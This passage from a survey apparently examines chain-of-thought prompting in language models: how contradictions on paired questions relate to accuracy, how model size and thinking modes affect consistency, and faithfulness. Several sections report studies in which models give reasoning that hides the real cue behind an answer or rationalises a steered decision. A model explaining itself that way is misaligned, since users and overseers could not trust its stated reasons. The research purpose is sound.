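| LLaMA-33B | 14.73% | 83.33% | 1.94% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.27% | 94.94% | 1.79% | 50.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.60% | 99.25% | 0.15% | 50.2% |
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
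| Coin toss | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

A model that switched from always answering "yes" to answering at random, with equal odds of "yes" and "no", would halve its inconsistency rate and raise its paired accuracy from 0% to 25%. Its question accuracy would stay at 50%, and its answers would still not depend on the order of events.

Even a partial switch has an effect. If a model says "yes" with probability p whatever the question, and each answer is independent, then I = p² + (1 − p)², while C and W are both p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the inconsistency rate is 82%, and C and W are 9% each. A model that always said "yes" could lower its inconsistency rate by 18 percentage points by randomly saying "no" to one question in ten.

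This matters most for small models that nearly always repeat their answer. Almost anything that made LLaMA-13B's answers vary would reduce its contradictions, including a longer prompt or a chain of thought full of mistakes. Paired accuracy would probably rise too, so both improvements together would still be weak evidence of better reasoning. A rise in C that clearly exceeded any rise in W would be better evidence.

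A low paired accuracy can also understate a model's ability. LLaMA-33B got fewer pairs right than random guessing would, but it answered 56.4% of single questions correctly. It got about 33 pairs entirely right and only about four entirely wrong, and guessing would be very unlikely to produce that ratio. Its answers contained some information about the order of events, but its strong tendency to repeat the same word hid most of it.

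The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. LLaMA-65B had a higher paired accuracy than LLaMA-2-70B and fewer contradictions, but its question accuracy was slightly lower because it also got both questions wrong in more pairs. The gap in question accuracy is under half a percentage point, which is too small to conclude that either model is better.

The same thing can happen when a new prompt reduces contradictions. If both answers in a contradictory pair become right, the model gains one correct answer, and if both become wrong, it loses one. Question accuracy therefore improves only if paired accuracy rises by more than half the fall in contradictions. This is why Llama-3-8B's question accuracy fell when Kim and Hwang had it review its own answers. On Qiu and colleagues' definition of inconsistency, contradictions fell by 13.0 points, but paired accuracy rose by about 4.7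 points, less than half as much.

For the three LLaMA models whose contradictions and paired accuracy both fell, question accuracy must have fallen further than paired accuracy, again assuming that every answer was clear. For example, if contradictions fell by 10 points and paired accuracy by 3, question accuracy would have fallen by 8.

Similar arithmetic applies to paraphrases, except that both questions then have the same correct answer. Faghih and colleagues calculated the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording (reliable capability), its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly in at least one wording. With only two wordings, these measures would be C, C + I/2 and C + I, where I is now the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They call the difference between the highest and lowest figures the "reliability gap", which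 for two wordings is I. Across their models, accuracy on the original wording was close to the average, but reliable capability was consistently lower.

### What a contradiction proves

The error rate on single questions is W + I/2. Since W cannot be negative, the error rate must be at least I/2, a minimum that can be calculated without an answer key. GPT-4's inconsistency rate of 27.23% means that at least 13.6% of its answers were wrong, and its actual error rate was 19.0%. For LLaMA-13B, the minimum is 49.6% and the actual rate was 49.8%. The two figures are close because nearly all of its errors were in contradictory pairs.

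This minimum is useful when nobody knows the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in chess evaluations, legal judgments and forecasts. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The sum of the two differed from 1 by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of 175 such pairs for GPT-4 and on 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In each of those cases, at least one forecast was off by more than 0.1, whatever the right probability was.

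A model that never contradicts itself can still have any error rate from 0% to 100%. For example, a model that understood every text perfectly except that it always swapped "before" and "after" would never contradict itself but would get every question wrong. Consistency is therefore necessary for full accuracy but not sufficient. If a model contradicts itself on 27% of pairs, its paired accuracy cannot exceed 73%. Lowering the inconsistency rate raises this maximum but does not necessarily raise accuracy.

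Machine-learning theorists use the same equation for two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. It applies here because reversing the model's answer to the "after" question gives a second answer to the "before" question. These two answers disagree exactly when the original answers contradict each other. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, proves that for yes-or-no decisions the average rate at which two classifiers are both wrong equals their average error minus half their disagreement, or W = error − I/2 in the notation used here. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) also proves this, and credits Lacasse and colleagues with stating it without proof in 2007.

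The theorists are interested in combining many classifiers by majority vote, where disagreement can be a good sign. If average error stays the same, more disagreement means fewer shared mistakes. The same is true of a before-and-after pair, but the extra contradictions also mean that fewer pairs are entirely right. If question accuracy stays at 80%, raising the inconsistency rate from 20% to 30% lowers the share of pairs with both answers wrong (W) from 10% to 5% and the share with both right (C) from 70% to 65%.

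Two networks that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anywhere from none of the items to a fraction 2ε of them, so disagreement alone sets only a lower bound on their error. But *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that for networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, the disagreement rate tracked even very small differences in test error, which made it a useful estimate of accuracy without an answer key.

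The inconsistency rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on the before-and-after test. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 27.2% of pairs but got 19.0% of questions wrong, and LLaMA-13B's inconsistency rate was almost twice its error rate. A tendency to answer "yes" to both questions in a pair, or "no" to both, explains much of this gap. One of the two answers is then right and the other wrong, so mistakes rarely occur together in a pair and nearly every one creates a contradiction.

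### GPT-4o, where both measures improved

The same equations recover the split from the question accuracy that Kim and Hwang reported. For GPT-4o's direct answers, C is 86.4% minus half of the 20.1% inconsistency rate, or about 76.3%, and the remaining 3.6% is W. For chain-of-thought prompting, the calculation starts from 90.4% and 17.4%. The rounded percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs:

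| GPT-4o on 224 pairs | Both right | Contradictory | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 171 (76.3%) | 45 (20.1%) | 8 (3.6%) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 183 (81.7%) | 39 (17.4%) | 2 (0.9%) |

GPT-4o got 12 more pairs right when it wrote out its steps. Contradictions and consistently wrong pairs each fell by six, so the inconsistency rate reflects only half of the improvement. In the LLaMA models whose paired accuracy fell, the number of consistently wrong pairs would instead have risen as contradictions fell.

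This split assumes that Kim and Hwang counted a pair as inconsistent when both answers were the same word, as Qiu and colleagues did. Under their broader general definition, "inconsistent" would mean any pair with a wrong answer (I + W). The same published figures would instead imply that written steps cut GPT-4o's consistently wrong pairs from 16 to 4 but raised its contradictions from 29 to 35.

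The published numbers help show which definition Kim and Hwang used. The number of correct single answers is twice the number of right pairs plus the number of contradictory pairs, so on the narrower definition, the number of correct answers and the number of inconsistent pairs must be both odd or both even. Both GPT-4o results fit this rule, with 387 correct answers and 45 inconsistent pairs for direct answers, and 405 and 39 for written steps. Across all the models and methods that Kim and Hwang tried on TempEvalQA-Bi, 19 of the 23 results fit. On the broader definition, a result would fit only if the number of consistently wrong pairs happened to be even. That would occur about half the time, so the probability of at least 19 of the 23 results fitting would be only about 0.1%. Kim and Hwang therefore very probably used the narrower definition on this test, and missing or unclear answers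 may explain the four exceptions.

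## What writing out the steps changes in an answer

A chain of thought becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the final answer depends on the chain as well as on the question. Call the question q, a chain r and an answer a. If the model samples its text, the probability of an answer is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r),

where the sum covers every chain the model could write. P(r | q) is the probability that the model writes a particular chain, and P(a | q, r) is the probability that it gives answer a after that chain. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, so it can return an answer that most other chains would not have reached. Self-consistency voting estimates the sum by sampling many chains.

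In the two-sentence story "Ana locked the shop at six. She had phoned her brother from the counter," the phone call came first, although the text mentions it second. The right answer to "Did Ana phone her brother before she locked the shop?" is "yes", and the right answer to "Did she phone him after she locked it?" is "no". A model that gets these questions in separate prompts writes a separate chain of thought for each and has to work out the order of events twice.

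| Order in the "before" chain | Order in the "after" chain | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| call, then lock | call, then lock | yes, no | both right |
| lock, then call | lock, then call | no, yes | consistently wrong |
| call, then lock | lock, then call | yes, yes | contradictory |
| lock, then call | call, then lock | no, no | contradictory |

Suppose each chain gets the order right with probability t, independently of the other, and the answer always matches the chain. The model then gets both questions right with probability t², gets both wrong with probability (1 − t)², and contradicts itself with probability 2t(1 − t). At t = 0.9, these come to 81%, 1% and 18%. At t = 0.1, the model mistakes the order of the sentences for the order of events in 90% of chains. It still contradicts itself on 18% of pairs, but it gets both questions wrong on 81%. A prompt that lowered t from 0.5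 to 0.1 would therefore cut contradictions from 50% to 18% of pairs, but it would also cut the share of pairs with both answers right from 25% to 1%.

The answer also has to match the chain. If t is 0.9 but the answer matches the chain only 90% of the time, the model gets 82% of single questions right and gives contradictory answers on about 30% of pairs.

This may explain why written steps often reduce contradictions. A model that habitually answers "yes" to both questions contradicts itself, whereas a model that works from a timeline, even a wrong one, tends to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The explanation is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by supplying the same timeline with both questions.

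### False premises and valid steps

A chain can be logically valid and still end in a false answer. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, taken from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. In the puzzle, Polly is a jompus, and the question is whether Polly is amenable. The correct answer is no, because jompuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are yumpuses, and yumpuses are not amenable. In one sampled chain, Mistral-7B combined a premise from the puzzle, that impuses are amenable, with one it had made up, that jompuses are impuses. It then concluded that Polly is amenable, which follows from those two steps but is false.

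Some mistakes recur every time a model answers, so its answers can agree and still be wrong. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenarios. When soup was on the stove and someone turned the stove on, people and models correctly chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the right answer was "colder", and both groups often got it wrong. Across all the scenarios, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of the models' neurons and found that those sensitive to a scenario's specific content were disproportionately responsible for the human-like pattern of answers. However, they mostly scored models by which of two words was more probable, so this is evidence about misreadings in general, not about written chains.

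In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small open models on four tasks whose questions each had two possible answers. When a model answered a question correctly, they edited its chain to include a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, this flipped more than half of each model's answers. Accuracy on this task was often about the same without the steps, so the models hardly needed them, but a misleading chain could still change the answer.

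Reasoning also does not reliably help models catch a bad premise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking switched on and off. Specious numbers influenced the models about as much as a plausible description of research methods did, and thinking made little difference.

### Steps written to fit an answer

Researchers call reasoning "post-hoc" when a model produces it after the answer is settled. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this by cutting each chain off after each sentence in turn and asking the model for an answer. If the answer stopped changing early on, the later steps were probably post-hoc.

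A chain can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, a problem called unfaithful reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a feature of the prompt can influence an answer while the chain gives other reasons. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of multiple-choice problems. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). In another, they added a remark from the user suggesting a randomly chosen answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They read 426 explanations that supported the suggested answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

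One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. With the ordinary prompt, Claude 1.0 explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered correctly. When the answer to every example in the prompt was (A), it wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". Compared with direct answering, writing out the steps made the models less sensitive to such cues when the prompt included worked examples, but did more harm than good when it didn't.

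Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's eventual answer could be predicted before it wrote any steps. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, every probe scored at least 0.988. On logical deduction, where written steps improved accuracy most overall, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. This fits the idea that the steps contribute more to the answer on logic problems, while on the easier tasks the answer is often determined before the steps are written.

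Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answer by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. Steering along the direction the probe had found flipped more answers than steering equally strongly in random directions. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the new answer. So the direction does affect answers, but they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. They had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

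Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a tool. A probe could often predict the decision before the reasoning began. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the chain of thought was then often a rationalisation of the new decision rather than an argument against it.

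An answer can be predictable from the start even if the model hasn't computed it yet. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step, how likely a response was to succeed. With thinking, the share of responses with a high chance of success at every step rose from 24% to 61%. The paper takes this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a model that reliably calculates 17 × 24 by writing out the steps would also have a high chance of success from the first step, even if it had not yet computed the product.

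*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes whether writing out steps changes a model's answer from whether those steps reflect the model's reasons, which earlier work had often treated as the same question. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without steps when they strongly favoured an answer from the start. Unfaithful chains were more common when they favoured an answer only weakly. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the chain misrepresents the model's reasons.

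Researchers also disagree about what a chain has to mention to be faithful. According to Cox and colleagues, fewer than 20% of samples from the reasoning models in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) mentioned that the model had used a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### Reversed questions with nothing planted in the prompt

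Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran a test much like the before-and-after test. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions comparing two items, such as whether one film came out later than another, and swapped the items in the second question of each pair. They asked 15 models each question ten times, telling them to reason step by step and adding no misleading cues.

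Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared their hemispheres and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Over 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

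Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" for that type of question. This is much stricter than counting contradictions, so their rates are not comparable with an inconsistency rate. The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

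A larger thinking budget slightly raised Claude's rate of unfaithful reasoning. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, the model gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" where it had previously declined to answer.

For the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs used different facts in the same argument, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer and then justify it, but say they have not established this. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then lead to the answer, but this cannot explain the 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed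 the same.

### Answers that do not follow from the steps

In the Great Depression example, LLaMA-65B put the events in the right order and then gave the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues produced the same kind of failure by steering. Some chains kept their true premises but ended in a conclusion that did not follow.

On simple factual questions, newer models seem to rarely reject a document in their reasoning and then give its answer anyway. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave models documents containing false answers and searched 2,263 responses that had accepted the false answer. He confirmed only one whose reasoning had rejected the document.

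The study mainly compared the chains of thought behind opposite answers. It used 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, and eight models, counting versions with thinking on and off separately. For the obscure subjects, Jeripity Venkata compared two prompts. One showed the model its earlier answer and then the conflicting document. The other instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

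He removed phrases such as "the document says" and used a program to score how similar the chains were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.784 for chains with opposite answers, 0.817 for chains with the same answer, and 0.140 for chains about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other.

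Jeripity Venkata concludes that reading a model's argument is the wrong way to find out why it chose its answer. The similarity scores don't fully support this. Most of each chain states facts about the subject that stay the same whatever the answer, so one decisive sentence would barely change the score. In the Seki example, the response that accepted the document suggested that there might be another person of the same name, which does support its answer. The results also vary by model. Only GPT-4o's chains were reliably less similar when its answers differed, and that result rests on just 12 pairs.

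### Agreement between a model's layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Only the last layer produces the next token, but researchers can also read a provisional answer from each earlier layer. Xie and colleagues define "internal consistency" as the share of earlier layers whose provisional answer matches the final one. This is agreement within a single response, so it differs from run-to-run, paraphrase and logical consistency.

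In tests of two Llama-2 models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8×7B on four sets of true-or-false questions, chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy but lowered the agreement between layers. Agreement was also usually lower when the final answer was wrong. For the Polly puzzle, 87.5% of the earlier layers agreed with the final answer in a correct chain, compared with 65.6% in a chain with a false premise.

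Xie and colleagues used this agreement to weight the votes of 40 sampled chains. They report gains of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, but their table shows that the baseline is a single greedy chain. The weighting added only 0.6 to 1.7 points over ordinary self-consistency voting, on average across the four sets. It added 1.5 to 2.3 points when they also used labelled examples to learn which layers to trust.

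The researchers think the layers disagree because the middle layers attend most to the question and the written steps, while later layers have the most influence on the answer and may not use all of that information. They did not intervene on the layers to test this. The weighted votes show that agreement between layers gives some information about whether an answer is correct, but they do not show why the layers disagree.

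### Longer reasoning and lost right answers

Further reasoning can also lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some questions about physics and tricky wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes correct. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar failures in a model that directs searches and other tools. The model found the answer in one search when it sent a neutral query without thinking, but with thinking it settled on a likely answer to part of the problem and searched for confirmation of that.

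Long chains often accompany wrong answers, but hard questions could cause both. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) therefore tested changes to how models reason on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced harmful self-correction. Having the model reason before it looked for a matching option also helped, because models had often worked backwards from the options to justify one.

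*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance often rises and then falls as chains get longer. Some models discard a correct answer supplied to them and resume thinking. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues, is that errors accumulate. If each step is correct 98% of the time and the model never fixes a mistake, a chain of 10 steps will be free of errors 82% of the time, and a chain of 40 steps 45% of the time. This is a simplification, because real models fix some mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead proposes that the model's capacity to attend to earlier text sets the limit.

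### Where written steps raise accuracy

Written steps help most when a problem requires calculation or formal logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. With chain-of-thought prompting, average scores rose by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

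Their own experiments on 14 models and 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or none on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. Across the datasets for knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those were on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU Pro.

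To find out why steps help, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from carrying out the plan. The model first wrote a plan for solving the problem, as a short program or a set of logical formulas. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to an outside program to solve. On many datasets, a plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain from written steps. Working through the plan did much better, especially on mathematics, and the outside program usually did best. These results directly support the idea that written steps help a model carry out operations and keep track of the results.

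The before-and-after test requires little of this. Most of the difficulty is in working out from the text when two events happened, and comparing them is then easy. That may be why Kim and Hwang found only small accuracy gains on this test. Llama-3-8B's larger gain on explicit dates is consistent with this explanation. But Sprague and colleagues ran the planning experiment only on mathematics and formal logic, so applying its results to the order of events is conjecture.

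### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks that writing out steps would make harder for language models. They chose six on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. For instance, people who describe a face can become worse at recognising it.

The table lists results for direct answers first, then for answers with written steps. All the results measure accuracy except those for the labelling task, where a higher number is worse.

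| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | 87.5 → 64.4% | 65.9 → 67.7% |
| Recognise a face | 64.0 → 51.2% | 97.8 → 94.8% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Spot a logical inconsistency (MNLI sentences) | 53.2 → 93.9% | 65.2 → 67.5% |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38 → 40% | 42 → 38% |
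| Choose the best of four similar apartments | 47 → 45% | 50 → 62% |

Most of the large losses in accuracy came on the first three tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, compared with 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In the apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% when it wrote out its steps, but largely because it often failed to give an answer.

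The labelling task shows how writing out steps can make a model consistently wrong. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the license plates identified every vehicle. With direct answers, GPT-4o learned all ten labels within two or three rounds. With written steps, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, probably because it kept applying the general rule to the two exceptions. When Liu and colleagues told the model to match license plates, the disadvantage disappeared. This suggests that the model could reach the right answers by reasoning but tended to choose the wrong strategy.

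The explanation for the grammar task is less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that some statistical patterns are easier to recognise than to put into words, for models as well as for people. Telling the models to use a more suitable method helped, but did not come close to closing the gap. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended this idea to tests of social bias and found important limits.

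Thinking can also lower scores on recent models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks that involve the individual characters in a word. With one worked example, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 0.899 to 0.819, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. *SyntaxBench* attributes the loss to format variation that the chains introduce on tasks the model already does well, but comparing scores with and without thinking does not test that explanation.

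## How the effect varies with model size

The effect of written steps depends on model size, in different ways for accuracy and consistency. The early evidence covers only accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested few-shot chain-of-thought prompting on models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On GSM8K word problems, every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters was less accurate with written steps than without them.

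| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with direct answers | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
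| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models scored close to zero on GSM8K even without chain-of-thought prompting, so other tests show more clearly what went wrong. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, the smallest LaMDA model's accuracy fell from 23.5% to 8.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, far below the 20% expected from guessing. Many of its chains probably ended without a usable answer. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, and that their chains could be fluent but illogical. Small models were also bad at arithmetic, and they failed even when they only had to apply the pattern in the worked examples to new words.

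Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see which errors a larger model would fix. Twenty were errors in understanding the problem, 18 left out a step, and seven had other faults. The largest PaLM fixed a substantial portion of each kind. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from 4 feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

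"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" notes that larger models often also get more training computation, so size may not be the cause. Its results support this caution. Written steps raised the accuracy of LaMDA with 68 billion parameters by only 2.5 percentage points, but raised that of a slightly smaller PaLM model by 20.3. The effect also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Written steps raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, but lowered it from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems, where it had little room to improve.

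A year later, the link with size looked weaker. Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, tested ten prompts on six models in early 2023, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.71 to 0.83 and that of Command-XL, a much smaller and weaker model, from 0.26 to 0.35. Flan-T5-XXL's score fell from 0.49 to 0.44, but its developers had trained it on two of the six datasets, which may have made its direct answers unusually accurate. There were only 198 questions per prompt, so most of these differences are uncertain.

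### Testing consistency with paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues provide the best evidence on how size affects consistency. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question several times, changing the sentence structure or the tone, and discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and a second model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this process 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

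The 13 models answered questions from four datasets, with deterministic decoding. SimpleQA has short factual questions, most of which these models cannot answer. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K and MATH-500 both have mathematics problems, and those in MATH-500 are harder.

The main measure is the mismatch rate, the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. Declining to answer has its own grade, so a model that answers one wording of a factual question incorrectly and declines to answer the others also counts as inconsistent.

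Some paraphrases may still have changed the meaning, which would make models look less consistent than they are. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement with the human reviewers rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. With this stricter check, the mismatch rate rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for their smallest Qwen 3 model and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% for their largest. Bad paraphrases therefore do not explain the difference between small and large models.

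### Six sizes, with and without thinking

To isolate the effect of size, Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, running each with thinking mode off and on. The first table shows accuracy on the original wording, and the second shows the mismatch rate. Each cell gives the percentage with thinking off, then on.

| Accuracy | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
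|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.0 → 0.7 | 20.4 → 21.3 | 62.7 → 84.0 | 58.9 → 90.3 | 35.5 → 49.1 |
| 1.7B | 1.1 → 1.1 | 16.9 → 53.1 | 83.1 → 90.5 | 80.7 → 98.4 | 45.5 → 60.8 |
| 4B | 1.7 → 1.7 | 35.7 → 67.5 | 90.8 → 95.2 | 90.5 → 99.3 | 54.7 → 65.9 |
| 8B | 3.0 → 2.3 | 47.4 → 72.9 | 93.2 → 95.9 | 81.1 → 100.0 | 56.2 → 67.8 |
| 14B | 5.0 → 3.2 | 62.6 → 76.1 | 94.6 → 95.5 | 94.4 → 99.3 | 64.2 → 68.5 |
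| 32B | 4.2 → 3.8 | 65.2 → 81.8 | 94.2 → 95.4 | 92.5 → 100.0 | 64.0 → 70.3 |

| Mismatch rate | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 | 18.0 → 18.1 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 | 17.1 → 10.1 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 13.1 → 9.1 |
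| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 | 11.3 → 8.3 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 | 9.2 → 8.8 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 | 9.7 → 8.8 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models are both more accurate and more consistent, and that thinking improves both. The averages mostly support this, but the benefits of thinking vary with model size. Thinking raised the smallest model's average accuracy by almost 14 points but left its average mismatch rate unchanged. The 1.7B model's consistency improved the most, by 7 points. For the 14B and 32B models, thinking lowered the average mismatch rate by less than a point and raised accuracy by about 4 and 6 points, respectively.

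Much of this pattern comes from SimpleQA. On the other three datasets, thinking lowered the mismatch rate at every model size, although some reductions were tiny. The 14B model's drop on GSM8K, for instance, was about two questions out of 970.

Even the largest model, Qwen 3 32B, remained sensitive to wording. With thinking on, it answered 87.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in at least one wording but only 69.8% correctly in every wording.

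Turning thinking off does not stop a model from writing steps in its ordinary reply. Qwen 3 0.6B got 62.7% of GSM8K right with thinking off, four times the score of the largest GPT-3 model with direct answers in 2022, so it was probably still writing out its working. On mathematics, the experiment therefore seems to compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning.

The two modes also cover different sets of questions, probably because Faghih and colleagues accepted a grade on the factual questions only when at least three of four grading models agreed. For the 1.7B model on TruthfulQA, 385 questions remained without thinking and 226 with it. The accuracy gain is too large to result from this difference, because correct answers rose from 65 to 120 even though there were fewer questions. The fall in the mismatch rate from 23.1% to 17.7% is less certain. On GSM8K, about 950 questions remained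 for the same model in both modes, so the fall in its mismatch rate from 11.4% to 7.2% is better evidence.

These results also cover only paraphrases. On the before-and-after test of logical consistency in Kim and Hwang's experiment, writing out steps lowered contradictions by about 8 points for both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.

### More consistent without being more accurate

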